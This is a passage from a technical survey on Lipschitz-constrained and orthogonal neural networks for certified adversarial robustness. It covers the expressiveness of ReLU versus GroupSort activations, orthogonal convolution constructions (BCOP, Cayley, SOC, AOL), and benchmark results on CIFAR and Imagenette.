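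Halving a classifier's output need not change its answers. If it answers "yes" when |x| exceeds 0.5, it can compare |x|/2 with 0.25 instead. But at x = 0.8 the score then clears its threshold by 0.15 instead of 0.3, so the certified distance halves. Similarly, dividing each layer's weights in a ReLU network by their norm, and rescaling the biases to match, changes no prediction. A norm limit therefore reduces margins first, and clean accuracy falls when the loss function requires larger margins than the network can produce. Strict orthogonality is more restrictive, because dividing a matrix by a single number cannot make unequal singular values all equal 1.

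Huster and colleagues showed that more depth or width does not help when the limit applies to the max norm, the largest sum of absolute entries in any row, which is the relevant norm for l∞ perturbations. They proved that if the max norms of a ReLU network's layers multiply to k, the sizes of all its slope changes along any straight line through the input space, plus the sizes of its slopes at the two ends, add up to at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the two ends add 1 each, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and n bends has a total of 2n + 2, so k must be at least n + 1. A W shape therefore needs a k of at least 4, although its Lipschitz constant is still 1, and sin(x), which never stops bending, would need an infinite k.

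They also claimed that the limit carries over to spectral norms, wrongly arguing that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its max norm. The column (1, 1), for example, has a max norm of 1 and a spectral norm of 1.41. Later work has shown that the spectral case is quite different.

Their experiments on MNIST found problems with both spectral norms and max norms. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and penalised the product of its two layers' weight norms. A stronger penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but it lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the region. The same happened on the training images, which suggests underfitting. Adding layers helped only slightly with spectral norms, and the deeper networks were hard to train with max norms.

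One remedy is to bound two layers together, using the largest norm of the product of their matrices over every pattern of units that are on or off, with the off units removed. For |x| this gives exactly 1. A layer of 500 units has 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns, so in practice people bound the maximum by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. On MNIST, penalising this tighter bound worked better than penalising the product of the two layers' norms, and the network learned a function whose slope varied more than a limit on that product would have allowed. The paired bound is still loose when two units can never be on together, because it includes patterns in which both are on.

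Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, dispute that the looseness of the product bound matters so much. They compared networks trained against the plain bound with four designs for 1-Lipschitz layers that are more elaborate. In autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, the plain bound gave the lowest reconstruction error at every code size they tried, 12–24% below that of principal component analysis, the classic linear method of compression. Instead of using ReLU, each unit in their networks output the pair (cos t, sin t), which moves round a circle at constant speed as t changes and so never goes flat. Much of the problem seems to come from the activation, since the older complaint still applies to ReLU networks. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) still treats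 a limit on the product of norms as a stronger restriction than a limit on the Lipschitz constant itself.

### How ReLU loses length

Suppose the inputs to a ReLU are negative as often as positive, and of similar size either way. The ReLU then removes about half of the vector's squared length, leaving about 71% of its length. An orthogonal matrix does not change a vector's length, so after ten such layers only about 1/32 of the original length is left. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation. Ordinary networks compensate with larger weights, which a norm limit of 1 rules out.

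A network can avoid losing gradient norm by raising its biases until most units stay on, but a unit that is always on only passes its input along, so the layer becomes linear. Anil and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect for networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that act on each unit separately, never decrease and have slope at most 1, as ReLU and tanh do. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 at almost every input, the network is linear.

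Their proof works backwards from the output. No layer can lengthen the gradient, so a gradient that ends up with length 1 must have length 1 at every layer. In the last hidden layer, every unit with a nonzero outgoing weight must therefore have slope 1 at almost every input, because a smaller slope would shorten the gradient. The last two layers then merge into a single linear one, and repeating the argument shows that the whole network is linear. The gradient of |x| has length 1 everywhere except at 0, but |x| is not linear, so no network of this kind can represent it exactly.

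Anil and colleagues found signs of the same conflict in networks trained on MNIST. They gave every layer orthonormal weights and scaled the networks to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. At the training images, the steepest slope of the ReLU network was closer to 8, while a network with GroupSort came much nearer to 10. A certificate for the ReLU network would still have to use the bound of 10. In ReLU networks without a constraint, almost no unit was active for more than 40% of the images. Tighter constraints kept more units active, and in the worst case about 10% of them were active for every image and so acted linearly.

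The theorem rules out an exact |x|, but not a close approximation. Consider a hidden layer with two units, whose output is a point in a plane. As x runs from −1 to 1, the point traces a straight line. Each further layer rotates the plane, which an orthogonal matrix can do, and then applies ReLU to one coordinate, which bends the negative half of the line. A large bias keeps the other coordinate positive, so ReLU does not change it. Bending by an angle θ shortens the bent half by a factor of cos θ. To produce |x|, the negative half must fold back by 180° onto the positive half. Two bends of 90° shrink it to zero length. Ten bends of 18° keep cos(18°)¹⁰, or 61%, of its length, and a hundred bends of 1.8° keep 95%.

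Every matrix in this network has a spectral norm of 1, so under a spectral limit a ReLU network can approximate |x| as closely as one likes, given enough layers. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (2026) proves the far more general result that networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, including functions with several outputs. The 2018 and 2019 results were commonly read as showing that norm-limited ReLU networks can't even approximate |x|. That is wrong for the spectral norm but true for the max norm, where the steepest V a network can make has slopes of −½ and ½. The new theorem puts no limit on width or depth, however, and a hundred layers is a lot for a rough approximation of |x|.

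### GroupSort

GroupSort avoids ReLU's losses because it only reorders values. With groups of two, Anil and colleagues called it MaxMin, and it yields |x| in a single step with orthonormal weights:

1. Multiply x by the column (1/√2, −1/√2), which gives the pair (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. Sort the pair, larger number first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. Multiply by the row (1/√2, −1/√2), which gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

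Both matrices have spectral norm 1, so here the product bound is exact.

They also proved that if a network with spectral norms of at most 1 computes a function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, its weight matrices can be made orthonormal, with all singular values equal to 1, without changing any output. This is possible because the gradient never passes through a direction with a smaller singular value, where it would lose length. The theorem does not cover functions that are flat in places, as a classifier's scores may well be.

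Anil and colleagues measured how much each activation restricts a network by estimating Wasserstein distances. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of data is the largest difference in average output that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between them. A restricted network finds a smaller difference, so a higher score means a more expressive network. In one test, they put one set at a single point and spread the other over a sphere of radius 1 around it. The true distance is 1, and the best function is a cone, the many-dimensional version of |x|. The table gives the scores. FullSort is GroupSort with the whole layer as one group.

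| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a second test they compared real images with images from a generative network and varied the constraint on the weights, either capping only the largest singular value or making the weights orthonormal.

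| Activation | MNIST, cap only | MNIST, orthonormal | CIFAR-10, cap only | CIFAR-10, orthonormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

Orthonormal weights and sorting each helped, and they helped most together. Both tests suit these methods, though, because the best function for computing a Wasserstein distance has slope 1 almost everywhere.

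The gains in classification were smaller. On MNIST, a fully connected network with orthonormal weights had an error rate of 1.25% with MaxMin and 1.54% with ReLU, while an ordinary ReLU network had 1.61%, or 1.27% with dropout. A strict constraint did not reduce clean accuracy on this easy dataset when Anil and colleagues could choose the Lipschitz limit from values between 0.1 and 100. On CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network and did not test a strict constraint. MaxMin reached 94.57% accuracy against ReLU's 95.29% with ordinary training, and 94.83% against 95.45% with a Parseval penalty. Sorting helps only when the norm limit is strict enough for ReLU's losses to matter.

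### What the approximation theorems cover

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. Their proof requires that some network in the family can take any two values the Lipschitz limit permits at any two points, which one linear layer can do. It also requires that, for any two networks f and g in the family, the family contains networks that compute their maximum and minimum at every input. They built these networks by running f and g side by side and sorting the two outputs with MaxMin.

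The construction works under a max-norm limit because stacking two matrices does not raise the largest row sum. It can fail under a spectral limit because stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can give a norm of √2. Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether the theorem holds under a spectral limit, which orthogonal weights satisfy. The 2026 theorem for ReLU networks implies that it does. MaxMin applied to (x, 0) returns ReLU(x) as its first output, so a GroupSort network can copy any ReLU network without breaking the limit.

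Residual networks offer another way round ReLU's losses. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b),

which are 1-Lipschitz when τ lies between 0 and 2/‖W‖², with ‖W‖ the spectral norm. The layer passes x along whole and uses ReLU only to compute a correction. If W is the row (−1/√2, 1/√2), b is 0 and τ is 2, the layer turns (x₁, x₂) into the larger and the smaller of the two numbers, so it is exactly MaxMin. They proved that networks of such layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The theorem puts no separate limit on the norm of the first linear layer, provided the whole network stays 1-Lipschitz. Existing implementations hold that layer's norm to 1, and the theorem does not cover them. A second theorem limits every layer explicitly and needs a width of only d + 3 for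 d inputs, with as many layers as the function requires.

### What finite networks learn

These theorems prove that a suitable network exists, but it may be very large. Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, gave the first upper bound on its size. For d inputs scaled between 0 and 1 and an error of at most ε, the bound is on the order of (2√d/ε)^(d²) units. With two inputs and ε = 0.1, that is about 640,000. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, reduced the bound to the order of ε^(−d) parameters, or about 100 in the same example, ignoring constant factors. They also showed that, up to logarithmic factors, no construction under their constraints can do better for all such functions. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, ε^(−d)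 is 10³⁰⁷² with ε = 0.1. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, so a good classifier may need far fewer parameters, but we cannot work out how many from these theorems.

Without norm limits, two layers are enough to approximate any continuous function. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) points out that nobody had yet proved the equivalent for Lipschitz networks of any fixed depth. González-Sanz and colleagues later showed that networks with pairwise sorting under max-norm limits need more depth as the permitted error shrinks, with at least one extra layer for each halving of the error if the last layer's weights stay bounded.

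Training may also fail to find a good network even when one exists. FullSort and MaxMin can express exactly the same functions, but on MNIST with orthonormal weights the error was 2.06% with FullSort and 1.25% with MaxMin. The 2019 theorem covered only max-norm networks, and these did worse than ordinary ones, with an error of 2.28% when they used MaxMin.

In small regression tests, GroupSort keeps its advantage over ReLU. Tanielian and colleagues fitted the wave sin(15x)/15, whose steepest slope is 1, from 100 examples. With orthonormal weights, the ReLU networks had slopes well below 1 and fitted worse than GroupSort. Unconstrained ReLU networks did slightly better than GroupSort on exact data, but they overfitted noisy data, with a Lipschitz constant of about 2.7.

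A more expressive activation has made little difference to image classifiers. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a simple function that MaxMin networks with spectral norms of at most 1 can never represent exactly. It rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −½ and ½, and then rises with slope 1 again, so its average slope approaches 1 over long distances. To make any bend, a MaxMin network must fold some direction of its hidden state back on itself. The fold brings points on opposite sides of it closer together, which keeps the network's average slope below 1 even over long distances. MaxMin networks with three layers failed to fit this function even on the interval from −3 to 3.

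Prach and Lampert then built an activation with the same shape, the N-activation, and proved that it can express every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function of one variable. The table compares it with MaxMin on images. Accuracies are in per cent, and CRA is for an l2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). The three layer types keep a convolution 1-Lipschitz in different ways. SOC layers are orthogonal up to a small numerical error, while AOL and CPL layers can shrink some directions.

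| Dataset | Layer type | Clean, MaxMin | Clean, N | CRA, MaxMin | CRA, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 72.7 | 72.9 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| | CPL | 74.9 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| | SOC | 74.5 | 74.5 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 43.1 | 43.2 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| | CPL | 43.8 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 31.2 |
| | SOC | 43.0 | 42.8 | 31.2 | 30.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | AOL | 30.4 | 30.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
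| | CPL | 28.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 19.3 |
| | SOC | 26.4 | 27.1 | 17.2 | 18.1 |

The N-activation never raised certified robust accuracy by more than 0.9 points, and it barely changed clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert concluded that a lack of expressiveness is not that important in practice and that other restrictions may hold these networks back. None of their networks certified more than 5.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 1, although by Huster's measurements a radius of 2.29 is possible in principle for 95% of images.

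### Directions that a layer cannot discard

A classifier should ignore much of its input, such as the brightness of the background. An ordinary layer can do this by giving the irrelevant direction a singular value near zero. The singular values of a square orthogonal matrix all equal 1, so it passes the variation on at full strength. The GroupSort activation does not shrink small changes either. On this view, an orthogonal network has to carry every irrelevant difference between images through to its last layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues raised this objection against Parseval networks.

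The objection is weaker than it looks because only square layers are bound in this way. A matrix with more columns than rows always discards some directions, and the last layer of a classifier has this shape. Sorting activations can also map distant inputs to the same output, as |x| does with 3 and −3. Designers also add steps that discard information. For example, the networks of Prach and Lampert drop half of their channels at the end of each of five blocks. The network must still learn to move irrelevant variation into the channels it later drops, which may be hard.

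The most direct evidence for the objection comes from image generators. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) found that a penalty pulling the discriminator's weights towards orthonormality did worse on ImageNet as the final layer got wider. Capping only the largest singular value let the network concentrate on a few directions, and it tended to use fewer than 100 in that layer. The paper suggested that orthonormal weights possibly did worse because they force the discriminator to use directions it does not need, but the experiment did not measure what the extra directions contained. BigGAN's discriminator also lost performance under strong orthogonality penalties.

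For classifiers, the objection remains a conjecture, like the suggestion by Bansal and colleagues that strict orthogonality hinders training in its later stages. The table above allows a rough check, because AOL and CPL layers can discard directions and SOC layers cannot. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the orthogonal SOC layers had about the same clean accuracy as the other two. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they were 4.0 points behind AOL and 2.2 behind CPL with MaxMin. This is what we would expect on harder data if the objection were right. But the layers differ in other ways too, and Prach and Lampert tuned the learning rates only on CIFAR-10.

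## Exactly orthogonal convolutions and their accuracy, 2019 to 2024

The SOC and AOL layers in that comparison came out of several years' work on the problem that a convolution can stretch its input even when its weights, laid out as a matrix, are orthonormal. Cisse, Huang, Bansal and their colleagues had all worked on the flattened matrix. From 2019 researchers tried to make the convolution itself orthogonal, either with a better penalty or with formulas that can only produce orthogonal filters. The formulas provided the certificates that Parseval networks lacked, but greatly reduced clean accuracy.

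### The norm of a convolution

Suppose a convolution slides a filter of three equal weights, 1/√3 each, along a one-channel signal. The flattened filter is a single row with norm 1, so its Parseval penalty is zero. But the convolution turns a constant signal of 1s into a constant signal of √3, or about 1.73, and the repeating signal 1, −0.5, −0.5 into zeros. Its singular values range from 0 to 1.73.

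Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet explain the mismatch in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*. A convolution copies its input into overlapping patches, then multiplies each patch by the flattened filter matrix. With K × K filters and circular padding, where the image wraps round at its edges, the copying multiplies the norm of every image by exactly K. Both operations are orthogonal apart from this factor, but the copying adds dimensions and the multiplication discards some, so the norm of the output depends on how the filters line up with the patches.

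Cisse and colleagues cancelled this factor by dividing the output by K, which is usually far too much. The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, and a filter of length 1 contributes a row of length 1 at every position in the image. If the layer has no more output channels than input channels, the squared singular values therefore average exactly 1 before the division and, for 3 × 3 filters, 1/9 after it. A typical singular value is then about a third, whatever the filters, and a few can reach 1 only if others fall well below a third.

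In 2019, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with the flattened kernel matrix made exactly orthonormal and divided by the kernel size. By the end of training, many singular values of the convolution they examined had gone to zero.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) proved in *LipNeXt* that a one-channel convolution with circular padding preserves length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. With three weights (a, b, c) and a long enough signal, the filter must be perpendicular to copies of itself shifted by one place and by two, so ab + bc = 0 and ac = 0. If a = 0 then bc = 0, and if c = 0 then ab = 0, so either case leaves one nonzero weight. Such a filter only moves the image or flips its sign, so an orthogonal convolution has to mix channels to do more.

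### A penalty on the whole convolution

The same shift test, applied to every pair of filters, gives an exact condition for a convolution whose output is no larger than its input. For filters Kᵢ and Kⱼ and a relative shift s,

⟨Kᵢ, shiftₛ(Kⱼ)⟩ = 1 if i = j and s = 0, and 0 otherwise.

The 2019 penalty of Wang and colleagues is the sum of the squared violations of this condition. Two 3 × 3 filters overlap at 25 relative shifts, and the older penalties on the flattened matrix include only the shift at which the filters coincide. For the filter with three equal weights, the inner products at shifts of one and two places are 2/3 and 1/3 in each direction, so the new penalty is 10/9, while the old one is zero.

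On CIFAR-100 the new penalty raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 from 75.3% to 78.1%, more than twice the gain from the flattened penalty. ResNet-34 reached 76.7% without a penalty, 77.5% with the flattened one and 78.7% with the new one. On ImageNet the gain was about one percentage point. These were ordinary residual networks with batch normalisation, so the penalty gave them no certified robustness.

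Achour and colleagues proved that a small penalty rules out a large error in the full matrix of a convolution, even though that matrix grows with the image and the penalty does not. The squared error, summed over all entries, equals the penalty times the number of output positions, and the error's spectral norm stays below a limit that does not depend on image size. For 128 input and 128 output channels, 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 2 (the filter moves two pixels at a time), a penalty of 0.000001 guarantees that the layer stretches no input by more than 1.7%.

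They also worked out when an orthogonal convolution exists. With circular padding, which wraps the image round at its edges, one exists for nearly every layer in common use. The exception is the 1 × 1 shortcuts with stride 2 in residual networks, which double the number of channels. With zero padding, the usual choice, an orthogonal convolution whose output is the same size as its input can use only the central weight of each filter, so it never combines neighbouring pixels. Most of the networks below therefore use circular padding.

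Achour and colleagues trained single layers on the penalty alone, in 44,924 configurations. Nearly all reached almost perfect orthogonality, except those whose full matrix is square. When they repeated the square cases from 100 random starts each, only 14% of the runs succeeded. In the failed runs, most singular values were still near 1, but a few were far from it, and a Lipschitz bound depends on the largest. They could not explain the failures. Square layers are common in residual networks, so their later experiments avoided them by alternating between, for example, 64 and 66 channels.

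### BCOP: orthogonal filters from projections

Li and colleagues' method, Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterisation (BCOP), builds a K × K filter out of pieces that are each orthogonal:

1. Turn an unconstrained matrix into an orthogonal matrix H with 20 steps of the Björck-Bowie iteration. H mixes channels at each pixel.
2. Turn a second unconstrained matrix into a matrix R with orthonormal columns, half as many as there are channels, and compute P = RRᵀ. Multiplying by P keeps the part of a vector that lies in a certain subspace and removes the rest.
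3. Form a filter two pixels tall, with P at one pixel and I − P at the other.
4. Make a filter two pixels wide in the same way from another matrix, and combine both with the result so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the filter is K × K.

The filter in step 3 leaves one part of the signal in place and shifts the rest by one pixel. With two channels, for instance, it might leave the first in place and shift the second. Such shifts preserve the signal's norm, and so does any combination of them.

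Gradient descent has trouble searching this space because the space consists of separate pieces. The rank of P is a whole number, so it can't change continuously. For 2 × 2 filters on n channels there are at least 2(n + 1)² pieces, or 8,450 for 64 channels, and training can't leave the one it starts in. Li and colleagues fixed the rank at half the number of channels. They proved that if the number of channels is then doubled, one piece contains every convolution their construction could build with the original number, though this takes four times as many parameters. The construction still can't produce some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions.

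A training step took 0.138 seconds with BCOP, compared with 0.041 seconds for the same network with ordinary convolutions. The network had four convolutional and three fully connected layers with GroupSort activations, and no batch normalisation or residual sums. Instead of strides, it used invertible downsampling, which rearranges each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels without losing information.

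On CIFAR-10 this network reached 72.16% clean accuracy and 58.26% certified robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255, compared with 61.20% and 51.96% for the best earlier network with a non-probabilistic certificate. PGD left 64.12% of the images correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy lies between 58.26% and 64.12%. When Li and colleagues froze the convolutions at their random orthogonal starting values and trained only the fully connected layers, clean accuracy fell to 47.70% and certified robust accuracy to 27.47%.

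### The Cayley transform, frequency by frequency

*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) uses a formula already known in manifold optimisation as a retraction. For any square matrix B, the matrix A = B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), so I + A is always invertible and (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ is orthogonal. For a whole convolution, however, A would have as many rows as the image has values, so inverting I + A directly is impractical.

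The Fourier transform breaks the problem up, because a circular convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately. For c channels, the weights at one frequency form a c × c matrix of complex numbers. The layer works as follows:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the input and of the filters, padded with zeros to the size of the image.
2. At each frequency, subtract from the weight matrix its conjugate transpose, which gives a skew matrix A.
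3. Multiply the input at that frequency by (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.
4. Transform the result back into an image.

With one channel, A at each frequency is an imaginary number iθ, and (1 − iθ)/(1 + iθ) always has magnitude 1. The layer therefore moves patterns by changing the phase of each frequency, without changing its amplitude. No value of θ gives exactly −1, so the method cannot represent convolutions that multiply some pattern by −1.

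In a trained network, the ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001 for layers that did not reduce the number of channels. The layer computes one matrix inverse per frequency, so a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels requires 1,024 inverses of 64 × 64 matrices. It took between 0.5 and 4 times as long as BCOP, depending on the network. The filter covers the whole image, so the layer still needs the Fourier transforms after training. Layers with different numbers of input and output channels need a variant. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) gives one for a matrix with more rows than columns. This variant splits the matrix into a square block U and a remainder V, uses A = U − Uᵀ + VᵀV, and stacks (I + A)⁻¹(I − A) on top of −2V(I + A)⁻¹. The only matrix to invert is I + A, which is the same size as U.

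### Skew orthogonal convolutions

The matrix exponential also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one, as in the exponential retraction. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses convolutions to compute the exponential's series term by term, so it needs neither an inverse nor a Fourier transform.

They first make the convolution skew-symmetric. Turning a filter upside down and back to front, and exchanging its input and output channels, transposes the matrix of the whole convolution. Subtracting this flipped copy from any filter M therefore gives a filter L whose full matrix is skew-symmetric. A single-channel 3 × 3 example has 0 in the middle, and every other weight is the negative of the one opposite. The layer then outputs

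X + L⋆X + (L⋆L⋆X)/2! + (L⋆L⋆L⋆X)/3! + …,

where ⋆ is convolution.

Stopping after k terms leaves an error of at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k!, where ‖J‖ is the spectral norm of the convolution with L. Singla and Feizi used 12 terms and scaled L to keep the norm below 1.8, which limits the error to 0.0000024 per layer. They also proved that for any skew-symmetric matrix, there is one with norm at most π that has the same exponential. With a norm of π, 12 terms would leave an error of up to 0.002.

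With twelve terms in the series, an SOC layer performs eleven convolutions where an ordinary layer performs one. Brau and colleagues point out that this extra computation continues after training, because the layer runs the series on every new input. Training a 20-layer network with SOC still took 54.6% less time than with BCOP, and clean accuracy and CRA on CIFAR-10 were higher by 2.82 and 3.91 points. At 30 layers or more, SOC led by at least ten points on both measures. That lead probably reflects BCOP's failure at depth as much as SOC's success.

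### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, gave up exact orthogonality and kept the guarantee. Their AOL layer takes any matrix P and divides each column i by

√(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ),

the square root of the sum of the absolute inner products between that column and all columns, itself included. They proved that the result never has a spectral norm above 1.

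If the columns are perpendicular, the division only sets their lengths to 1 and the layer is orthogonal. Otherwise, some singular values fall below 1. For the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each sum is 1.6, and after the division the singular values are 1 and 0.5. Small inner products add up in wide layers. In the earlier example of 512 filters whose inner products are all 0.01, each sum is 6.11 and every singular value but one falls to about 0.40. Such a layer produces smaller margins, so training should push the columns towards being perpendicular. Prach and Lampert found that, after training, the product of a layer's full matrix with its transpose was close to the identity, apart from a few entries.

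For a convolution, the sum runs over all shifts as well as all columns. Computing it takes one convolution of the filter with itself, and the amount of computation does not depend on the image size. After training, the division becomes part of the weights, so prediction is as fast as with an ordinary layer. This construction also allows zero padding, and it is the easiest of the four to add to an existing network.

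### The price on CIFAR

Prach and Lampert collected the published results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives all figures as percentages, with CRA at a radius of 36/255. ECO is another exact construction, but it only allows widely spaced filters that span the whole image. The later SOC network uses a different activation.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 CRA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 CRA |
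|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutions | 83.4 | 0 | – | – |
| BCOP | 72.2 | 58.3 | – | – |
| Cayley | 75.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| ECO | 72.5 | 55.5 | 40.0 | 25.4 |
| SOC | 76.4 | 61.9 | 43.1 | 29.2 |
| SOC, later network | 76.4 | 63.0 | 47.8 | 34.8 |
| AOL, largest | 71.6 | 64.0 | 43.7 | 33.7 |

Unconstrained wide residual networks of the period, such as those of Bansal et al. and Zhang et al., reached about 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and around 80% on CIFAR-100. The constrained networks scored 20 to 24 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 32 to 40 points lower on CIFAR-100.

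Orthogonality is just one cause of that gap. Prach and Lampert's simple unconstrained network reached only 83.4%, and the constrained designs also had to do without batch normalisation and ordinary residual sums. Trockman and Kolter raised the accuracy of Li and colleagues' BCOP network from 72.16% to 75.11% by retraining it with a different learning-rate schedule. A difference of two or three points between rows of the table is therefore weak evidence about the layers.

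AOL's position is due in large part to its loss function, which penalised small margins. Its largest network still certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, against 35.5% for the later SOC network, and the same AOL network certified 23.7% at a radius of 1.

Comparing the layers in the same network is a fairer test. Trockman and Kolter did this with the Li network on CIFAR-10, averaging five runs. "Flattened" means they orthogonalised the flattened filter matrix exactly and divided by the kernel size. Spectral normalisation only divides the convolution by an estimate of its largest singular value. AutoAttack and the certificates both use a radius of 36/255.

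| Layer | Clean (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.33 | 65.13 | 59.16 |
| BCOP | 75.11 | 64.62 | 58.29 |
| Flattened, Björck-Bowie | 74.47 | 66.10 | 57.50 |
| Flattened, Cayley | 73.92 | 65.95 | 57.48 |
| Spectral normalisation | 71.69 | – | 55.71 |

The flattened method did surprisingly well, given how much the division by K shrinks a typical signal. It lost one or two points of clean accuracy and CRA, but was slightly more robust under attack. This may be because photographs are mostly smooth, and filters that average neighbouring pixels pass smooth patterns at nearly full strength even after the division. Trockman and Kolter suspected that exact orthogonality would help only in deeper networks. They also tried limiting the Cayley network's Lipschitz constant to 0.85, which gave 74.35% clean accuracy and 59.99% CRA. They suggested that control over the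 constant might matter more than orthogonality.

Their largest network, a wide residual one, reached 82.99% clean accuracy and 73.16% under AutoAttack, but only after they rescaled the inputs, so it has no certificate at that radius. An adversarially trained network with extra data reached 91.08% and 72.91% at a radius of 0.5, which is 3.5 times the radius used for the orthogonal network. Orthogonal networks were therefore well behind adversarial training in measured robustness, although they had the advantage of provable robustness.

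The best choice of layer depends on memory, computing time, architecture and target radius, so Brau and colleagues do not recommend a single one. They refer readers to a systematic comparison of memory use, speed and CRA by Prach and colleagues, which they say shows that layers with a built-in residual term, such as CPL, perform better.

### The coefficient sweep of Achour and colleagues

The coefficient λ of an orthogonality penalty can be adjusted to change the balance between clean and robust accuracy, whereas an exact construction gives one balance unless the loss or the Lipschitz limit changes. Achour and colleagues tried seven values of λ, from 10 down to 0.00001 in factors of ten, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 160 × 160 images. For comparison, they trained the same networks with ordinary convolutions and with Cayley layers. They ran each setting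 ten times and attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD at an l2 radius of 36/255.

The CIFAR-10 network had nine convolutional layers and reached about 91% clean accuracy when unconstrained. With a penalty weight of λ = 10, the convolutions were strongly orthogonal and clean accuracy was close to that of the Cayley network. At λ = 0.1 and 0.01, the penalised networks had higher clean accuracy than the Cayley network and about the same robust accuracy, and their steepest measured slopes were still very close to 1. Weaker penalties let the singular values spread out and moved clean accuracy towards that of the unconstrained network.

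On Imagenette, the network had 15 convolutional layers and reached about 83% clean accuracy without constraints. Lowering λ from 10 to 0.01 raised clean accuracy considerably and made the attack only slightly more successful, so robust accuracy rose too. The same happened on CIFAR-10, but less visibly. Achour and colleagues judged 0.001 the best compromise on Imagenette. At the smallest values of λ, clean accuracy matched the unconstrained network's.

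So part of the clean accuracy lost to strong orthogonality brought no extra robustness, at least against this attack. But the attack was mild. A perturbation of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 76,800 values of an Imagenette image, changes each value by about 0.13 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has fewer values, the change is about 0.65. A larger radius might have favoured a larger λ. Achour and colleagues did not report certified accuracy, and the penalty alone does not guarantee any.

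Training was much faster with the penalty than with the exact construction. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lengthened an epoch by 5%, while the Cayley layers took 2.2 times as long as the penalised ones. On Imagenette, compared with the ordinary network, the penalised network took 1.1 times as long and the Cayley network took 6.5 times as long, because the number of frequencies grows with image size.

The useful range of λ also fell by a factor of ten or more from the small images to the larger ones. Wang and colleagues had likewise used a tenth of their best CIFAR-100 coefficient on ImageNet. A value tuned on CIFAR is therefore a poor guess for larger images, and repeating a seven-value sweep, with ten runs per value, is practical on Imagenette but would take a great deal of compute on the full ImageNet dataset.

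## Loss functions and the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, 2018 to 2022

Achour and colleagues could trade clean accuracy for orthogonality by changing one coefficient, and much of the certified accuracy of Prach and Lampert's AOL networks came from a loss function that penalised small margins. Neither result shows whether a robust classifier must lose some clean accuracy. From 2018, some researchers argued that the trade-off is inherent in the data, while others blamed the training methods, particularly the loss function.

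### The case for an inherent trade-off

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to its fitted curve for l∞ attacks, a model with 80% clean accuracy can be fooled by perturbations about a third as large as those needed to fool a model with 60%. The paper suggests that a model must become sensitive to small differences to tell similar classes apart, such as breeds of dog, and that an attacker can exploit this sensitivity. These classifiers were not trained for robustness, so the trend does not show what happens when models are.

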